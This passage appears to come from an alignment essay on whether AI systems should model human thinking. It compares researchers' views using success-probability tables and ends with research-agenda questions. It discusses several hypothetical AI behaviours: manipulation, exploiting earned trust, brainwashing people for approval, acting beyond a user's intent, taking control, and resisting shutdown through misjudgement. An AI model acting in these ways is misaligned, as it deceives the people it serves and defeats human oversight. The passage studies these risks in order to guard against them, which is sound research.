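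The second route becomes the better choice when the first route's safety drops below 5%. At 3%, for example, the first route's chance of success is only $0.9\times0.03=0.027$. With these numbers, someone who prefers to avoid human models has to think that a useful system with them would almost certainly be unsafe, not just that they add some risk.

Shah guessed that amplification was more than 100 times more likely to work, which is a larger ratio than in this example. To get a ratio of 100 without changing the safety figures, we would have to cut the second route's chance of being workable from 5% to 0.6%.

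That is a very confident prediction. Shah was less confident when he considered whether scientific knowledge alone could let someone take over the world. He said he would bet against it but that 99% confidence was probably a bit too high. The rest of the gap might come from his doubt that a system could learn to reason well about science without copying people. These were offhand guesses in a spoken conversation, so the exact ratio matters less than the reasons for it. Most of the gap comes from doubt about whether the route would work at all, and the arguments about manipulation and audits have little bearing on that.

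### When it helps to try both

Garrabrant wanted researchers to study both routes because they carry different kinds of risk, alien reasoning on one and undetected manipulation on the other, and because success with either would be enough. During the conversation, he backed away from claiming that either risk was larger on average.

That works only if the other route is still available after one fails. In the example, the route with human models fails 46% of the time. Developers fail to build a useful system 10% of the time, and they can then try the other route. The other 36% of the time, they build a system that works but is unsafe. If it takes control or causes a catastrophe, nobody can try the other route.

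The table assumes that developers try the second route only if the first turns out to be unworkable, and that the chances for the two routes are independent.

| Plan | Chance of success if the human-model route is 60% safe | If it is 3% safe |
|---|---|---|
| With human models only | 54.0% | 2.7% |
| Without human models only | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| With human models first | 54.5% | 3.2% |
| Without human models first | 55.8% | 7.1% |

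Developers do better if they first try working without human models, even when that route will probably fail, because it usually fails harmlessly. In the 60% column, this order stops being better if the delay it causes adds more than about a 2.6% chance that somebody else's system causes a catastrophe in the meantime. The case for it is therefore much stronger for a developer with a long lead.

Garrabrant's argument is stronger when applied to research, which doesn't require anyone to deploy both kinds of system. He said the route without human models seemed bad but "higher variance", and that researchers might find something nearby that was less bad. Suppose the route with human models has a 10% chance of success. The route without them has a 50% chance if one hopeful idea is right and a 1% chance otherwise, and the idea is 10% likely to be right. The second route would succeed 5.9% of the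 time, so without more information developers should choose the first. If research could show in advance whether the idea was right, developers could pick the better route each time and succeed 14% of the time.

If the approach with human models had a 54% chance of success, the same research would be worth nothing, because even a favorable result wouldn't change which approach to choose. So Shah and Garrabrant could agree completely about systems without human models and still disagree about whether to study them.

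The two routes are also less independent than the table implies, because both depend on tools for reading a system's internal activity. Overseers need such tools to check that a system isn't thinking about people, and Shah's hopes for amplification rely partly on them too.

### Listing benefits and side effects

Critch and Krueger take one research topic at a time and list what it would help with and what harm it might do, without giving an overall verdict. They call models of human thinking "dual use" and give the example of an assistant whose boss receives a long email. It ends by asking whether her law firm would take on a new client, one she very much wants, but she replies with only a brief thank-you. The assistant guesses that she never reached the last line and tells her to read the email again. He can help because he has a model of her attention, but somebody could use the same model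 to hide a bad clause in a contract.

They list four uses for such models.

- An AI system could help people judge the safety of other systems if it took the quirks and limits of human thinking into account.
- Researchers could infer preferences more accurately. If $B$ is the process that turns a person's preferences $p$ into behaviour $b$, they have to solve $B(p)=b$ for $p$, and a better account of attention and memory improves $B$.
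- A system could hand over control more safely. A self-driving car, for example, has to allow for its driver's reaction time.
- A system could propose better compromises between people whose disagreement comes from something like a difference in memory.

Critch and Krueger weigh the usefulness of human models against the risk of manipulation and the loss of independent safety tests. They also warn that a system that learns people's preferences might win their trust by satisfying their short-term wishes, and later exploit that trust. A system that can infer people's beliefs could absorb human knowledge on a huge scale, which would remove one of the main barriers to AI that humanity can't control.

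They don't assign weights to these items, so the list can't show whether a particular project should go ahead. The list shows that the benefits and harms often come from the same knowledge. They conclude that researchers need to judge how and when to share and use human models.

Street sorts the opportunities and risks by context, starting with one person talking to a language model and then moving to groups. The table gives some of her examples.

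| Context | Opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| One user who states a goal unclearly | The system works out what she meant | It takes her frustration with her boss as a wish to resign and sends the email |
| One user who wants support | The system responds to how she feels | She becomes dependent on it or tells it too much |
| A group whose members disagree | The system helps them reach a consensus | It gains too much influence over their affairs |
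| A negotiation | The system gets its user better terms | People without such a system lose out |

The first risk comes from an inaccurate human model and would shrink if the model improved, but the other three can occur even when the model is accurate. On negotiation, Street cites simulations by de Weerd and colleagues in which agents did better the more levels of "I think that you think" they could follow, up to five. Most people can't follow more than five levels, so a system that could might make decisions that people find very hard to understand.

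She adds that moods and beliefs change quickly, so a system aligned with someone's current state of mind can soon be out of date.

Sorting by context explains why the same ability can be welcome in tax advice and worrying in a negotiation. Sorting this way is most useful for a system that does one job. A developer who releases a general chatbot can't choose the context, because people will use it for tax advice, for negotiations and for company when they are lonely.

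### Positions in 2025 and 2026

In the 2021 discussion, Steven Byrnes, a researcher funded by the Astera Institute, objected that a system unable to interact with people seemed uncompetitive and unlikely to help solve alignment. He has since worked on a design in which human models would be central.

Byrnes studies how to align artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns roughly as a human brain does. *My AGI safety research* (2025) describes two kinds of plan. Developers could try to give the system a particular desire, such as wanting to obey people or to invent a better solar cell. Or they could design its reward using ideas from human social instincts, on the grounds that at least a few people turn out wise and kind. He discussed a similar choice, between controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI, in Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it’s Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*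 (2025). By the end of 2025, he thought both kinds of plan had severe problems that might have no solution.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) develops the second plan. One part of the reward, called Sympathy Reward, would make the system feel good when it thinks a friend is happy. Another, Approval Reward, would make it feel good when it thinks a friend admires it. The system can't get either reward without a model of what people feel and think.

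Byrnes sees many of the dangers that worried Kumar and Garrabrant. A system with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. One that wanted admiration might brainwash people into admiring it. He adds that people may behave well partly because they fear getting caught, and a far more powerful system would not have that fear. He takes seriously the reply that people can also be proud of their honesty when nobody is watching, but he isn't sure that this pride would last.

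He thinks the goal for such a system has to be one that developers can code, that makes the world more resilient to misaligned superintelligence, and that sounds reasonable enough for people to follow the plan. He tentatively favours a system that takes pride in finding the truth and sharing it, even when others disagree. He assumes that rival groups could build similar systems within a year or two at most, and describes his task as finding plans that are merely "doomed" rather than "super-doomed".

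Byrnes's pessimism sounds much like Garrabrant's, but it has led him to put human-like social motives inside the system. So pessimism about the usual methods makes approaches that are unlikely to work more attractive, but it doesn't by itself favour the ones that avoid human models.

General language models don't seem to have changed many minds in this debate. In 2021, one participant cited GPT as encouraging evidence about imitation, because users could make it write as almost any kind of person by describing that person in the prompt. Another doubted that users could choose whom it imitated so easily. Shah's later work on MONA still relies on human approval, consistent with his earlier view that researchers should accept human models and deal with the consequences.

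Byrnes is not reassured that today's language models are often helpful and cooperative. In *My AGI safety research*, he guesses that they will level off before they reach AGI as he defines it, though he admits that they hadn't yet. His more cautious argument, which doesn't depend on that guess, is that nobody knows what form AGI will take, so different researchers should prepare for different kinds.

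### Questions for a research agenda

A research agenda has to start with the task, because the task largely determines how much a system needs to know about people. Researchers should also ask whether they can divide the task and give only the parts that concern people to a system that knows about them.

Researchers next choose the source of feedback. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that some technical results from amplification, debate and assistance games might carry over if an algorithm supplied the feedback instead of a person. Researchers could make that substitution one task at a time and measure the loss in performance. Where the loss is small, the system may not need to learn from its overseers.

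If the system does need a human model, researchers have to specify which one. Garrabrant suggested a thought experiment for amplification in which well-intentioned aliens replace all the people involved. As he understood the method, it should still solve physics problems almost as well. If that is right, facts peculiar to humans aren't essential to the method, and developers can try to leave them out. A social problem would still require facts about people, but Garrabrant thought they could come from a separate source.

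The role of the person being modelled also matters. In 2021, one participant imagined asking an amplified system whether it likes bananas. A system that imitates someone who cares above all about improving the world may ignore the question and explain how to save lives. Shah replied that developers should choose a person who tries to do what the user wants. An agenda that aims only to "imitate a good person" doesn't specify whether that person would do so.

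Researchers also need to decide who can inspect the human model and what those people can compare it with. A user can correct a chatbot's guess about her age, but she can't easily tell whether it has classified her as gullible. An outside tester might find out, but only if the developer gives access to the chatbot's internal activity.

Finally, researchers proposing an agenda have to explain what happens if the human model is wrong. A city can run fewer trains if its transit planner overestimates how many people will ride a line, but people may have no way to correct an AI system that misjudges whether they really want to shut it down.
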